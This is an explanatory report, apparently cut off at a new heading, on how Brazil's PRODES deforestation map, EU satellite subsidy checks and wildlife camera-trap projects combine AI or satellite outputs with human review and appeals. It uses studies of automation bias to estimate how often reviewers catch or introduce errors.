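The person who works a piece of land knows things about it that a reviewer cannot see on a screen. A farmer may know that the "forest" in last year's image was an old orchard, or that the clearing along the fence belongs to a neighbor. The farmer also has a strong reason to report a mistake that could lose them a loan. Some people therefore want landholders to be able to see what the map shows about their land, submit evidence against it, and get an answer from someone who can change the map.

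Letting landholders contest the map directs checking to the places where an error would hurt someone, and the agency spends nothing on the many areas that nobody disputes. But landholders have a reason to object only when the map wrongly shows a clearing on their farm. Hardly any will report a clearing that the map missed, so objections alone would remove false positives and leave most false negatives in place. Landholders can also be mistaken or dishonest, so somebody still has to examine their evidence.

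Brazil and the European Union use satellite monitoring to help decide which farmers get public money or subsidized loans, and both let farmers respond to the result.

### People draw most of the PRODES map

PRODES is the Brazilian government's annual survey of cleared native vegetation. The space research institute INPE began it in the Amazon in 1988 and now covers the whole country. Almeida, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental*, explain how INPE's analysts make the map. They compare a satellite image from the current year with images from the two years before, looking for changes in color, shade, shape and texture. They draw an outline, called a polygon, around each area where native vegetation was mostly intact a year earlier and is now gone. A mask covers everything they mapped as cleared in earlier years, so the same land cannot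 count twice. A senior auditor then reviews the entire map, according to INPE's March 2026 statement, *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes*.

Until 2022, this visual interpretation was the only method. INPE is now working on AI to automate parts of the mapping, but it does not say how much of the work software does. The dispute over PRODES is therefore mostly a test of an appeal channel and offers little evidence about how well people correct a model.

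The way polygons are dated can matter a great deal to landholders. A polygon carries the date of the image in which analysts found the clearing, although the owner could have cleared the land at any time since the previous year's image. Suppose INPE's 2019 image of a farm dates from June 10, and the owner cleared a field there in early July. The clearing first appears in the 2020 image, so the polygon has a 2020 date. Brazil's credit rule has a cutoff of July 31, 2019, so the polygon is dated after the cutoff even though the owner cleared the land before the cutoff.

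Polygons are also permanent. INPE keeps them on the map if the owner had a permit, and even if the forest grows back.

Clearings that the analysts missed in one year and found in a later one go into a separate category called "residue". INPE advises against using them to judge whether a farm complies with environmental rules, because their dates are uncertain. This protects owners from being judged on an unreliable date, but an owner whose clearing was missed at first may never have to account for it.

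The smallest clearing that counts is 6.25 hectares for forest in the Amazon and one hectare elsewhere. The Amazon figure dates from when analysts traced clearings by hand from printed images at a scale of 1:250,000, on which one square millimeter represents 6.25 hectares. INPE now also maps Amazon clearings between 1 and 6.25 hectares, but it publishes them separately and advises against using them for compliance checks.

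### How a polygon can block a loan

Brazil's National Monetary Council, which sets the rules for rural credit, decided in December 2024 that before lending, banks would have to check PRODES for any clearing of native vegetation on the farm after July 31, 2019. The rule was due to take effect in January 2026, but two weeks beforehand the council postponed it to April 1 for farms larger than four "fiscal modules", a unit of land whose size varies from place to place, and to January 2027 for smaller farms.

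The council had a good reason to begin with the larger farms. *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), the finance ministry's proposal for the change, cites a study of the properties the rule could bar from credit. About 85% were smaller than four modules, but these smaller properties contained only 33% of the cleared area. Starting with the other 15% would cover two-thirds of it and involve far fewer borrowers. The ministry treats these figures as estimates because the study could not establish which clearings were legal and did not capture every state permit.

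The environment ministry overlays the PRODES polygons on the farm boundaries in the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR) and shares a list of affected properties with the central bank, so banks do not inspect satellite images themselves. The ministry's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* describes this step as a simple intersection of the two maps. A farm goes on the list if clearing since July 2019 totals more than 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado or Pantanal, or 2 hectares in the Atlantic Forest, Caatinga or Pampa. The ministry says an overlap creates no presumption of illegality.

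A listed farm nevertheless cannot get rural credit until its owner produces documents. Bronoski (2026), in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, lists three options:

- a permit for the clearing from the responsible environmental agency;
- a plan to restore the land or bring it into line with the law;
- a technical report proving that no clearing took place after the cutoff date.

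Owners dispute the map only when they submit the technical report. An owner who presents a permit or a restoration plan accepts that the clearing happened and argues about its legal status.

Farm boundaries are another source of error, because owners often declare them without an official survey. When INPE reviews a polygon and finds that the overlap between a clearing and a farm lies entirely within 60 meters of the farm's boundary, it treats the overlap as a mismatch between two imprecise maps. Almeida and colleagues write that nobody should refuse credit because of such an overlap.

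The environment ministry's description of its method includes no such margin. In the Atlantic Forest, a strip 60 meters wide and 350 meters long covers 2.1 hectares, which is enough to put a farm on the list. INPE would not review that overlap at the owner's request, because it considers it acceptable. The farmer could therefore lose a loan over that overlap, unless the ministry or the bank applies the margin at some other point.

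### How INPE reviews a disputed polygon

To contest a polygon, the owner registers on INPE's website and enters the farm's CAR number and the 36-character identifier of each disputed polygon. The owner can find the identifier in the downloadable map's data table, with the help of mapping software. INPE welcomes photographs and technical reports but does not require them. Its analysts re-examine the case and reply with a technical note within 60 days. INPE adds any correction to the official data by the next release, and the environment ministry updates its list whenever INPE updates the map.

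INPE gives different accounts of who may request a review. The March statement opens the process to any citizen, and INPE's *Service Channels* refers only to "the user". The more detailed guide by Almeida and colleagues restricts requests to the farm's owner, whether a person or a company, and companies that represent the owner. Under the guide's rule, a tenant who needs credit to plant a crop would have to persuade the owner to request a review.

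The analysts remove a polygon only if they find that it does not match the reference image for that year. A permit makes no difference, because PRODES does not record whether a clearing was legal. This is a sensible rule for a map of lost vegetation, and it keeps INPE's analysts out of legal disputes. But the owner has to know to take mapping errors to INPE and permits to the bank. Somebody with a valid permit who appeals to INPE could wait two months only to learn that the polygon is correct.

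Two months can also be too long for a farmer who needs money before planting. Nassar (2026), in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, complains that INPE's reviews are slow enough to endanger a loan. He heads Abiove, the association of Brazil's vegetable-oil industry, and gives no figures on delays. His criticism is still somewhat credible because he otherwise defends PRODES, calling it perhaps the best system of its kind in the world.

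In Nassar's experience, false positives are rare in the Amazon, but he accepts the farm groups' view that they are frequent in the Cerrado. If that is right, they are more common in the region with more clearing. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) puts deforestation in the Legal Amazon at 3,335 km², and the institute's figure for the Cerrado in the same year is 5,517 km².

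### Orchards, fallow fields and eucalyptus

The Confederation of Agriculture and Livestock of Brazil (CNA) published advice for farmers on the day the banks' duty began. In *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) report that mistaken findings of deforestation had cost farmers access to credit and insurance. Some of these farmers had removed an old fruit orchard, prepared a fallow field for planting, or replaced eucalyptus with coffee.

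The CNA does not say how many such cases there were or identify the farms, so others cannot check them. The cases are plausible, though, because analysts at MapBiomas Alerta also found that timber harvests on plantations were a common cause of false alerts in some regions.

The PRODES method suggests how such an error could arise. If analysts have already recorded an orchard as cleared land, the mask covers it, and removing the trees cannot create a new deforestation polygon. But if they mistook the orchard for native forest when they made the base map for 2000, it would remain outside the mask, and the mistake would have no consequences until the owner cut down the trees, perhaps 20 years later. An old photograph or a receipt for fruit could then be more useful than rechecking the latest image.

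The CNA's main legal objection would apply even if the map were perfect. It argues that under Brazil's Forest Code, an environmental agency has to identify an offense and give the owner a chance to respond, and only an embargo can restrict credit. Under the credit rule, the bank withholds the loan before the farmer has a chance to prove that the clearing was legal. The CNA adds that checking legality is the job of the state, which has analyzed only 7.2% of the registrations in CAR.

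The confederation took these arguments to Brazil's Supreme Federal Court on April 15, 2026. It asked the court to suspend the rule, arguing that it punishes farmers before they can defend themselves, according to the agribusiness consultancy DATAGRO. The CNA also complains that the rule sets no deadline for a bank to examine a farmer's documents. This is a strong practical objection, since a farmer could win the dispute after the planting season has ended. The case went to Justice Gilmar Mendes, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

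In a statement also reported by DATAGRO, the farm caucus in Congress accepts that PRODES is efficient but objects to the legal uncertainty it causes for borrowers. Nassar describes two bills that would go much further than improving appeals. The Senate bill would prohibit using PRODES to check for cleared vegetation. The lower house bill would ban penalties based on remote detection and require the authorities to notify owners in advance.

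Advance notice would be useful on its own. The CNA advises farmers to search the map before they apply for a loan, and those who don't may learn about a polygon only when the bank turns them down. A notice sent when INPE publishes the polygon would give them months to contest it. Banning penalties based on satellite data would be a much larger change, because inspectors cannot visit every farm. Nassar instead wants public agencies to check for permits themselves and publish the results, and wants owners to have a fast way to regularize their land.

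Weakening the check can also let subsidized credit reach farms that cleared land illegally. The news organization Repórter Brasil found farms in Mato Grosso that kept receiving this credit despite records of illegal clearing, as Bronoski reports. Banks could have turned those farms down if the rule had started in January 2026 as planned. Nationally, about 15% of public rural credit from 2019 to 2025 (831,000 loans worth R$92.4 billion) went to properties with alerts for clearing or degraded vegetation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026). Some of the clearing was legal, so the total does not show how much credit the rule would have stopped.

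### Do few challenges mean few errors?

In a statement on March 31, 2026, INPE responded to the claim that PRODES makes many mistakes. It cited tests in which outside bodies, such as the Federal University of Goiás, compared the map with stratified random samples of points.

| Area tested | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amazon forest, 2022 | 98.8% |
| Non-forest vegetation in the Amazon | 96% |
| Cerrado, 2022 | 94.3% |
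| Atlantic Forest, 2023: natural vegetation and recent clearing | 99% |
| Atlantic Forest, 2023: older clearing included | 88% |

INPE concludes that accuracy exceeded 94% in every case, but its own figure for the Atlantic Forest is 88%. The difference may matter for credit, because a farmer's eligibility can depend on whether a clearing is recent or old, and accuracy was lower when the test included older clearings.

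Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a farmer disputing a polygon. Clearing is rare, so a map can be right about almost the whole region and still have low precision, as in the lynx example. INPE's statement does not give the precision of the polygons. For the Cerrado, it reports 17 errors among 697 points in natural vegetation, but these figures are not enough to calculate the share of polygons that are wrong.

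INPE also cites the rarity of objections as evidence of quality. Its database contains 6,502,535 polygons for 2001 to 2024, and by 2024 people had contested 683 of them, about one in 9,500. The polygon counts below are approximations calculated from INPE's percentages.

| Result of the review | Share of contested polygons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| INPE changed the date | 43% | 294 |
| INPE made no change | 26.06% | 178 |
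| INPE removed the polygon | 2.48% | 17 |
| Not specified | about 28% | 194 |

INPE changed the date or removed the polygon in at least 45% of the cases, so the small number of removals alone makes the map look more reliable than it is. A changed date can matter as much to a borrower as a removal if it moves the clearing to before July 31, 2019. INPE does not say how many of the new dates moved a clearing across that cutoff or the cutoffs in other agreements.

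People mostly contest polygons they believe are wrong, so the 45% figure can't be applied to the whole map. The low number of challenges also doesn't show that errors are rare. Even if 99% of the polygons were correct, about 65,000 would be wrong, roughly 95 times as many as people had contested.

Owners also had less to gain from a challenge in those years. INPE's count ends in 2024, before the new rule required banks to consult the map, and many of the polygons date from before August 2019 and are irrelevant to that rule. Some owners did already have a reason to object, because agreements in the beef and soy trades exclude farms with PRODES clearings after certain dates. A count of challenges since April 2026 and their results would be more informative, but INPE does not appear to have published one.

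Figures on refused loans would help too. According to Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão de Agricultura e Reforma Agrária n° 6, de 2025* (2025), a Senate committee asked the central bank about rural loans blocked or refused under this rule and two related ones. The bank replied in July 2026. Even a full count of refusals would need to separate those caused by map errors from those involving legal clearings or owners who lacked the right papers.

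The best way to measure the problem would be to draw a random sample from the ministry's list of affected farms and investigate each one with the owner's help. That would show how many polygons are wrong on farms whose owners never appealed.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The council postponed the banks' duty again on May 12, 2026. Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) sets three new starting dates:

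| Size of farm | Banks must check from |
|---|---|
| More than 15 fiscal modules | January 4, 2027 |
| More than 4 and up to 15 | July 1, 2027 |
| Up to 4 | January 3, 2028 |

The last date also applies to land reform settlements and traditional communities whose land is registered as a single collective property. The resolution also lets banks accept a commitment that an owner has signed with the state environmental agency to regularize a property cleared after July 2019.

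The rule had been in force for 41 days when it was postponed. INPE has 60 days to answer a challenge, so even a farmer who objected on the first day might not have received an answer by then. That period is far too short to show whether the appeal channel works when loans depend on it.

INPE may receive many more requests for review once the duty returns. The 831,000 loans to properties with alerts average about 119,000 a year. If one in a hundred led to a request, INPE would receive almost 1,200 a year, compared with 683 contested polygons in total up to 2024. This estimate is rough because one farm can have several loans and the ministry's list uses different criteria from the alerts. Still, a small rise in the share of owners who object could make the 60-day limit hard to meet.

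The later date for small farms gives their owners more time but does not make an appeal easier. These owners make up most of the borrowers the rule could affect. A technical report costs a small farm a larger share of its income, so even a free appeal channel can exclude owners who cannot afford the evidence.

### Farm subsidies in the European Union

The European Union makes the farmer's response part of the normal check. Many EU farm subsidies depend on how much land a farmer uses and what they do with it. Since 2023, member states have had to monitor that land with an Area Monitoring System, which relies mainly on the EU's Sentinel satellites. Before then, most agencies inspected only a sample of farms each year.

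Software compares images of each parcel taken through the season with the farmer's claim, for example that a meadow has been mown. The images may support the claim, contradict it or be inconclusive. Staff can apply expert judgment to the unclear cases or ask for more evidence, often a photograph the farmer takes with a phone app that records the place and time. A farmer who receives a warning can answer it with a photograph or correct the claim before the agency settles the payment.

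The timing is a major advantage over the Brazilian arrangement. A farmer can easily photograph a mown meadow in July, but the photograph is of little use the following spring. The farmer also doesn't have to look up a polygon's identifier or commission a report to answer a simple question about one field.

Photographs cannot fix one-sided reporting, because a farmer has no reason to contest a payment that the software approved by mistake. EU countries therefore also have to assess the quality of their systems every year by a common method and correct any weaknesses they find. This assessment can examine accepted claims as well as rejected ones.

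Satellites do some of these checks better than others. The sharpest Sentinel images have pixels of 10 meters, so a strip of flowers 5 meters wide never fills a whole pixel. In a 2020 review of early satellite checks, the European Court of Auditors found that countries were progressing more slowly in monitoring environmental and climate requirements than in checking ordinary area payments. The farmer's photograph may be the main evidence that a flower strip exists, and an agency that relies on it has to make sure it shows the right field.

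## Do human checkers catch the model's errors?

Review makes the data more accurate only if people correct more of the model's answers than they spoil. Let c be the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its right answers that they replace with wrong ones. If the model's error rate is e, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The term e(1 − c) is the share of outputs with errors reviewers miss, and (1 − e)w is the share with errors they add. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors and spoil 2% of the right answers, the results for 1,000 outputs depend heavily on the model's original accuracy.

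| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 |

These reviewers improve the data only if the model's error rate is above w/(c + w), or about 2.8%, where c is the share of wrong answers they correct and w is the share of right answers they spoil. At a 2% error rate, the model gets 20 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Even reviewers who corrected all 20 would barely reduce the total number of errors, because they would also spoil about 20 of the 980 right answers.

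Reviewers cannot correct errors they never see, as in the lynx example, so c also depends on what the software shows them. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see but see only half of all errors, c is 45%. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested a classifier on pictures from a British hedgehog survey. At a 95% confidence threshold, its recall for hedgehogs was only 0.12 before retraining.

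### Volunteers and AI in the Serengeti

The most direct test on wildlife pictures comes from the project behind Snapshot Serengeti. In *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024) compared the AI's labels with those produced after volunteers had also classified the pictures. Experienced wildlife researchers supplied the reference labels for 5,314 captures, each a set of one to three pictures taken when the camera was triggered.

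The AI's answer affected how many volunteers had to review each case. If the AI reported a wildebeest with 80% confidence, the project accepted the label once the first five volunteers confirmed it. Labels for most other species needed 10 to 15 votes, and the research team decided any case without a majority after 15.

The AI alone was wrong for 34.89% of the captures. With volunteers, the error rate fell to 8.73%, and it fell for 42 of the 44 species classes.

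| Species | Error rate, AI alone | Error rate, AI and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Wildebeest | 7.63% | 5.93% |
| Zebra | 5.63% | 1.25% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.24% | 9.5% |
| Cheetah | 37.95% | 4.82% |
| Leopard | 35.48% | 4.30% |
| Caracal | 82.76% | 3.45% |
| Aardwolf | 37.19% | 44.63% |
| Steenbok | 100% | 48.57% |

Volunteers helped most with animals that were rare in the AI's training images but are easy for people to recognize. The AI was trained on only four images of caracals and usually mislabeled caracals as lions, but people can tell the two apart by their ears and tails. Steenbok, a small antelope, were still mislabeled almost half the time after review.

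The two species for which people made the results worse both resemble other animals in the park. Many volunteers labeled aardwolves as striped hyenas, perhaps because they were eager to see a hyena. They also confused Thomson's gazelle with Grant's gazelle and impala, even though a field guide explains the differences. Majority voting does little to correct these errors because many volunteers make the same mistake.

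The overall improvement would be smaller in an ordinary survey. The researchers put every available record of rare species into the test set, which raised the AI's error rate and gave volunteers more to correct. On a more typical set of test images, the same classifier had been right 89.4% of the time.

The study reports only the errors before and after review, so the formula gives only limits for c and w. Volunteers corrected at least 75% of the AI's errors (c) and spoiled at most 13% of its right answers (w). The first limit assumes they spoiled no right answers, and the second assumes they corrected every error. Volunteers must have spoiled at least 2.4% of the right answers for Thomson's gazelle and at least 12% for aardwolves, even if they corrected none of the AI's errors.

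These rates are for volunteers' votes combined by software, and a single reviewer would probably do worse. The paper also does not say whether the volunteers saw the AI's label. If they did not, the experiment measured how well people identify animals unaided, which is easier than rejecting a plausible but wrong label from the AI.

### What agreement between people and AI is worth

Data from MammalWeb, a British camera-trap project, allow a comparison of people with different levels of commitment. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025), registered volunteers, visitors using touch screens in a Newcastle museum, and an AI model classified the same 4,849 image sequences. The model had not been trained on pictures from those camera sites.

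| Source of the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Registered volunteers, individual answers | 94% |
| Registered volunteers, most common answer | 97% |
| Museum visitors, individual answers | 55% |
| Museum visitors, most common answer | 71% |
| AI | 78% |

A museum visitor reviewing this AI would be a poor safeguard. The researchers instead compared the human and AI labels afterward and kept the sequences where they matched.

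| Human label compared with the AI's | Sequences that matched | Accuracy of the matches |
|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 3,676 (76%) | 96% |
| Most common answer, registered volunteers | 3,321 (68%) | 97% |
| Most common answer, museum visitors | 1,713 (35%) | 98% |

Labels on which visitors and the AI agree can be very reliable, even if neither is especially accurate alone, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose visitors are right 71% of the time and the AI 78%, independently, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong species a fifth of the time. They would agree on the right species for 55.4% of pictures and on a wrong one for 1.3%, so about 98% of their matching labels would be right. But if the visitors copied the AI, every label would match and only 78% would be right.

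The figures in the second table apply only to the sequences that matched, which were probably easier than the rest. Registered volunteers reached 97% without the AI, so combining the two mainly saved time. One volunteer and the AI could settle many sequences that would otherwise have waited for several votes. A person still had to deal with the 1,173 sequences where the first volunteer and the AI disagreed.

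Matches on "nothing" (no animal) were also less than 95% reliable, plausibly because volunteers tend to choose that answer when an animal is blurred or partly out of view. With these matches excluded, the fastest rule produced 2,230 animal labels that met the researchers' 95% standard, covering 46% of all sequences.

### How often experts are wrong

Both studies treated the experts' labels as correct. Testing the experts themselves requires animals whose identity somebody knows by another route.

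In *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately people could tell 16 captive snow leopards apart in photographs without AI. Eight people, half of them experts, received sets of photographs from 40 occasions and used the animals' spots to decide which sets showed the same leopard. The experts misclassified 9.9% of the occasions and the non-experts 14.6%.

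The most common mistake was to treat one leopard as two. Each expert added an average of 2.5 nonexistent animals. The extra animals also made recaptures look rarer, which raised the statistical model's estimate of how many leopards the cameras had missed. Population estimates were about 33% too high for the experts and 37% too high for the others. An error of that size could easily hide a decline in a threatened species.

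Recognizing an individual leopard is much harder than recognizing the species, so the 9.9% does not apply to species identification. Seven of the eight observers misclassified the same occasion, so a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake. That result is still relevant to any review that relies on a second opinion.

Telling similar species apart can be difficult too. In *Linking camera-trap data to taxonomy* (McKibben and Frey, 2021), 34 students and field technicians tried to distinguish two New Mexico chipmunks, one common and the other listed by the state as endangered, from pictures of museum specimens. Specialists had identified the specimens from skull measurements as well as fur. This test also involved no AI. People using a field guide and published species descriptions were right 78.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A key made specially for the two chipmunks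 raised this to 93.0%.

The key also made people's confidence more informative. Before any further training, "very confident" identifications were always right with the key, compared with 91.2% of the time with the published guides. Better reference material could therefore help a lot in programs that ask reviewers to separate two similar species. These observers were beginners with chipmunks, but McKibben and Frey cite Meek and colleagues, among others, as evidence that even experts misidentify similar species in photographs.

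The camera also affects reviewers' accuracy. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) compared three volunteer projects that did not use AI. The volunteers' combined answers matched the experts' for 97.9% of images in Snapshot Serengeti, 93.5% in a project in the Peruvian Amazon and 83.4% in one in Kenya. The Kenyan cameras took one picture each time they were triggered, while the others usually took three. The projects also differed in habitat and in how many people saw each image, so the number of pictures may explain only part of the gap. The results still suggest that a reviewer's error rate from one project may not hold in another.

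Comparable error rates for people who interpret satellite images are harder to find. MapBiomas and INPE both have a second person audit an analyst's work, but their figures for rejected alerts and map accuracy do not measure how often two analysts would disagree about the same image. An agency could find out by giving a random sample of alerts to two analysts working independently. If they disagree in 10% of cases about whether forest was cleared, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be higher, because the comparison does not detect mistakes that both make.

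### How iNaturalist confirms a record

Some platforms confirm records through agreement between users. On iNaturalist, people upload photographs or sound recordings of plants and animals, and other users help identify them. The site's software also suggests names. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record with a date, a location and a photo or sound can become "Research Grade" when more than two-thirds of its identifiers agree on a species.

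Two people are enough to make an iNaturalist record research grade if they agree on the identification. If three people identify it and one disagrees, the record does not qualify because agreement must exceed two-thirds, as loarie (2019) confirmed to a user in *2/3 identifiers agree, but observation not research grade*. A beginner's vote counts as much as a specialist's, according to *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024). iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* explains that the formula slightly favors dissent because people who disagree with a popular identification are often right.

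iNaturalist has tested the results several times. It draws a sample of records and asks users with experience of those species and places to identify them again. The first test, reported in iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*, found 13 wrong Research Grade records, eight of which belonged on a different branch of the tree of life. A second test by iNaturalist (2024) put accuracy at 97% for Research Grade records and 79% for those that still needed identification. The third, by iNaturalist (2024), covered 10,000 records with more than 2,750 validators and gave 95% for Research Grade, as did iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

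The consistency is reassuring, but the tests all assume that the validators' identifications are accurate (iNaturalist, *Journal archives for January 2024*, 2024). The validators also seem to have known what earlier users had decided, since iNaturalist asked them to add an identification even to records that were already Research Grade. People may be less likely to question a name when they can see that several others have accepted it. If one record in ten were wrong and validators let half of those pass, the test would report 95% accuracy instead of 90%.

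A blind test would avoid that problem. In the mailing-list discussion *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie (2017) proposed having specialists identify records through a "blind" version of the tool. iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update* describes an early batch of 1,156 expert identifications, of which 88% matched the existing name or made it more precise and 8% contradicted it. That batch was not limited to Research Grade records, so the 88% is not directly comparable with the later 95%.

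Outside checks have produced different results. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that 50 experts examined plant records from three Australian national parks and found 97% of the Research Grade ones accurate. A small informal analysis cited in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) found only about 85% agreement with an expert. The researchers considered it unclear whether accuracy across the whole archive was closer to 85% or 95%, because the checks covered different species and places and used different definitions of an expert.

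None of these figures shows whether users judge independently of the AI. An observer can choose the software's suggestion, and a second person can then press "Agree". iNaturalist (2019) asks people to agree only if they can tell the species from its lookalikes themselves, but the agreement rule does not test whether they can. Observers can also agree with someone else's identification of their photograph. According to the list of related topics in DianaStuder (2022), in *Should an observation require 3 IDs to reach "research grade"*, users asked the site to remove that option and it declined. The Skeptic's *iNaturalist's flaws leave people with a false impression* argues that a likely-looking suggestion makes it very easy to say "sure, why not". This is an opinion, but the experiments on automation bias make it believable.

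Records can be mostly accurate even when human checking is weak. Suppose the AI suggests the wrong species for 10 of 100 photographs, observers accept eight of those suggestions, and a second user agrees with four of the eight. If all 90 correct suggestions are also confirmed, 94 records become Research Grade. About 96% of them are right, even though 40% of the AI's mistakes got past both the observer and the second user.

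Copied answers could also make the AI look more accurate than it is. The forum post *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* explains that the site tests its image model against names that users have agreed on, with no separate expert standard. When users accept a wrong suggestion, the test can count it as correct. To measure this effect, the site would need to have specialists identify two sets of similar records blind, one that began with an AI suggestion and one that did not, and compare the results.

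Newer records may also be less accurate. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum user studying a later iNaturalist test noticed that the shares of incorrect and uncertain identifications appeared to rise gradually for more recent observations. Growing reliance on AI suggestions could explain this, but so could the shorter time other users have had to correct recent records.

### What happens when the AI's suggestion is wrong

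Few experiments have deliberately shown people wrong AI suggestions for species. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 136 people, divided into experts and non-experts by a bird identification test. Each person named 12 birds without help, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own. The AI was wrong about six of the 12. For some people the explanation was a written description of the bird's features, and for others it was three similar pictures.

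| Group | Explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Written | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts | Pictures | 8% | 43% |
| Experts | Written | 48% | 57% |
| Experts | Pictures | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone scored 50%, as would anyone who accepted all its suggestions. The non-experts scored close to that. They gained a lot from the AI's right answers, but their results give little evidence that they could recognize its wrong ones.

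Experts finished with a higher score than the AI, so they did add something, but they also abandoned many correct answers. Wrong advice was more persuasive when the pictures offered to explain it matched the AI's answer. Among experts who saw pictures, those who had named a bird correctly and then received wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time, on average, if the pictures did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three pictures showed the species the AI had wrongly named.

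Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's label therefore doesn't preserve their first judgment if they can revise it afterward. The MammalWeb researchers' approach would preserve it, because separate labels are compared and disagreements go to someone else.

In another bird experiment, reported in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people accepted or rejected the AI's answer. The wrong answers they most often accepted included a Forster's tern labeled as a common tern and a California gull labeled as a western gull. Environmental programs most need reviewers to catch these confusions between similar species, since even a quick look would probably catch an obviously wrong label.

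There is even less direct evidence for land cover. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people satellite images and an AI that confused golf courses with meadows 60% of the time and glaciers with clouds 80% of the time. Each group had only 23 to 25 people, and telling a glacier from a cloud is a different task from deciding whether a farmer cleared native savanna or an old pasture.

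### Evidence from other kinds of checking

Larger experiments on automation bias come from other fields. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. They measured "undercorrection" (1 − c) and "overcorrection" (w).

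The share of errors people caught depended on what they had to know to spot them. They caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table the suggestion was right, but recognizing this required some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted it.

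Some judgments in species and land-use review are easy and others are difficult. Noticing that an animal labelled "lion" is a zebra requires little knowledge, but deciding whether regrowth counts as native vegetation requires a definition and some experience. A single value of c for a whole review could therefore be misleading.

People also made fewer corrections when correcting took more work. Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy changed little. Wildlife Insights and iNaturalist both make it quick to agree with a label, which could push reviewers toward accepting it. MapBiomas may instead push analysts toward rejecting alerts, because confirming an alert means redrawing its outline, while rejecting it only requires recording a reason.

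Skepticism of AI was the strongest predictor of catching errors, although skeptics also rejected more correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best, in which case better instructions would help more than money.

Experienced professionals also make more mistakes when an AI tool's suggestion is wrong. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% and 19.8%.

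The most experienced group had a c of 45.5% and a w of 17.7%, as defined above. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases (30%). Review by this group would lower that error rate only to about 29%, and review by the inexperienced group would raise it to about 38%.

Those numbers should not be applied to wildlife photographs. The radiologists were choosing a category on a graded scale, where competent readers can differ, while a photograph shows either a zebra or some other animal. The study's first ten suggestions were also all correct, to build trust, and the later ones were wrong more often than a good classifier's would be. The study is more relevant to identifying gazelles, small rodents or degraded forest, where reviewers are often unsure and a suggestion can sway them.

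In an experiment with simpler images, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample. People without AI misclassified 4% of those samples, while those with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had received information about AI errors. Since people could do the task without AI, the suggestions caused most of the additional mistakes, not the difficulty of the task. The information about AI errors did little to prevent these mistakes while the AI was giving advice.

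People can also distrust an AI that is right. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the esophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Training reviewers only to be suspicious could therefore raise both c and w, which would do more harm than good when the model is usually right.

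A monitoring program can measure both rates for its own reviewers by mixing pictures or alerts with known answers into the ordinary queue, some with a deliberately wrong AI label, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If c is about 70%, 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate it to within about nine percentage points. If w is about 2%, 750 correctly labeled items would be enough to estimate it to within about one point. The planted errors should include mistakes the model actually makes, especially between similar species, because a reviewer who catches every zebra labeled as a lion may still miss most cases where one gazelle species is labeled as another.

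## Which outputs should a limited review cover?

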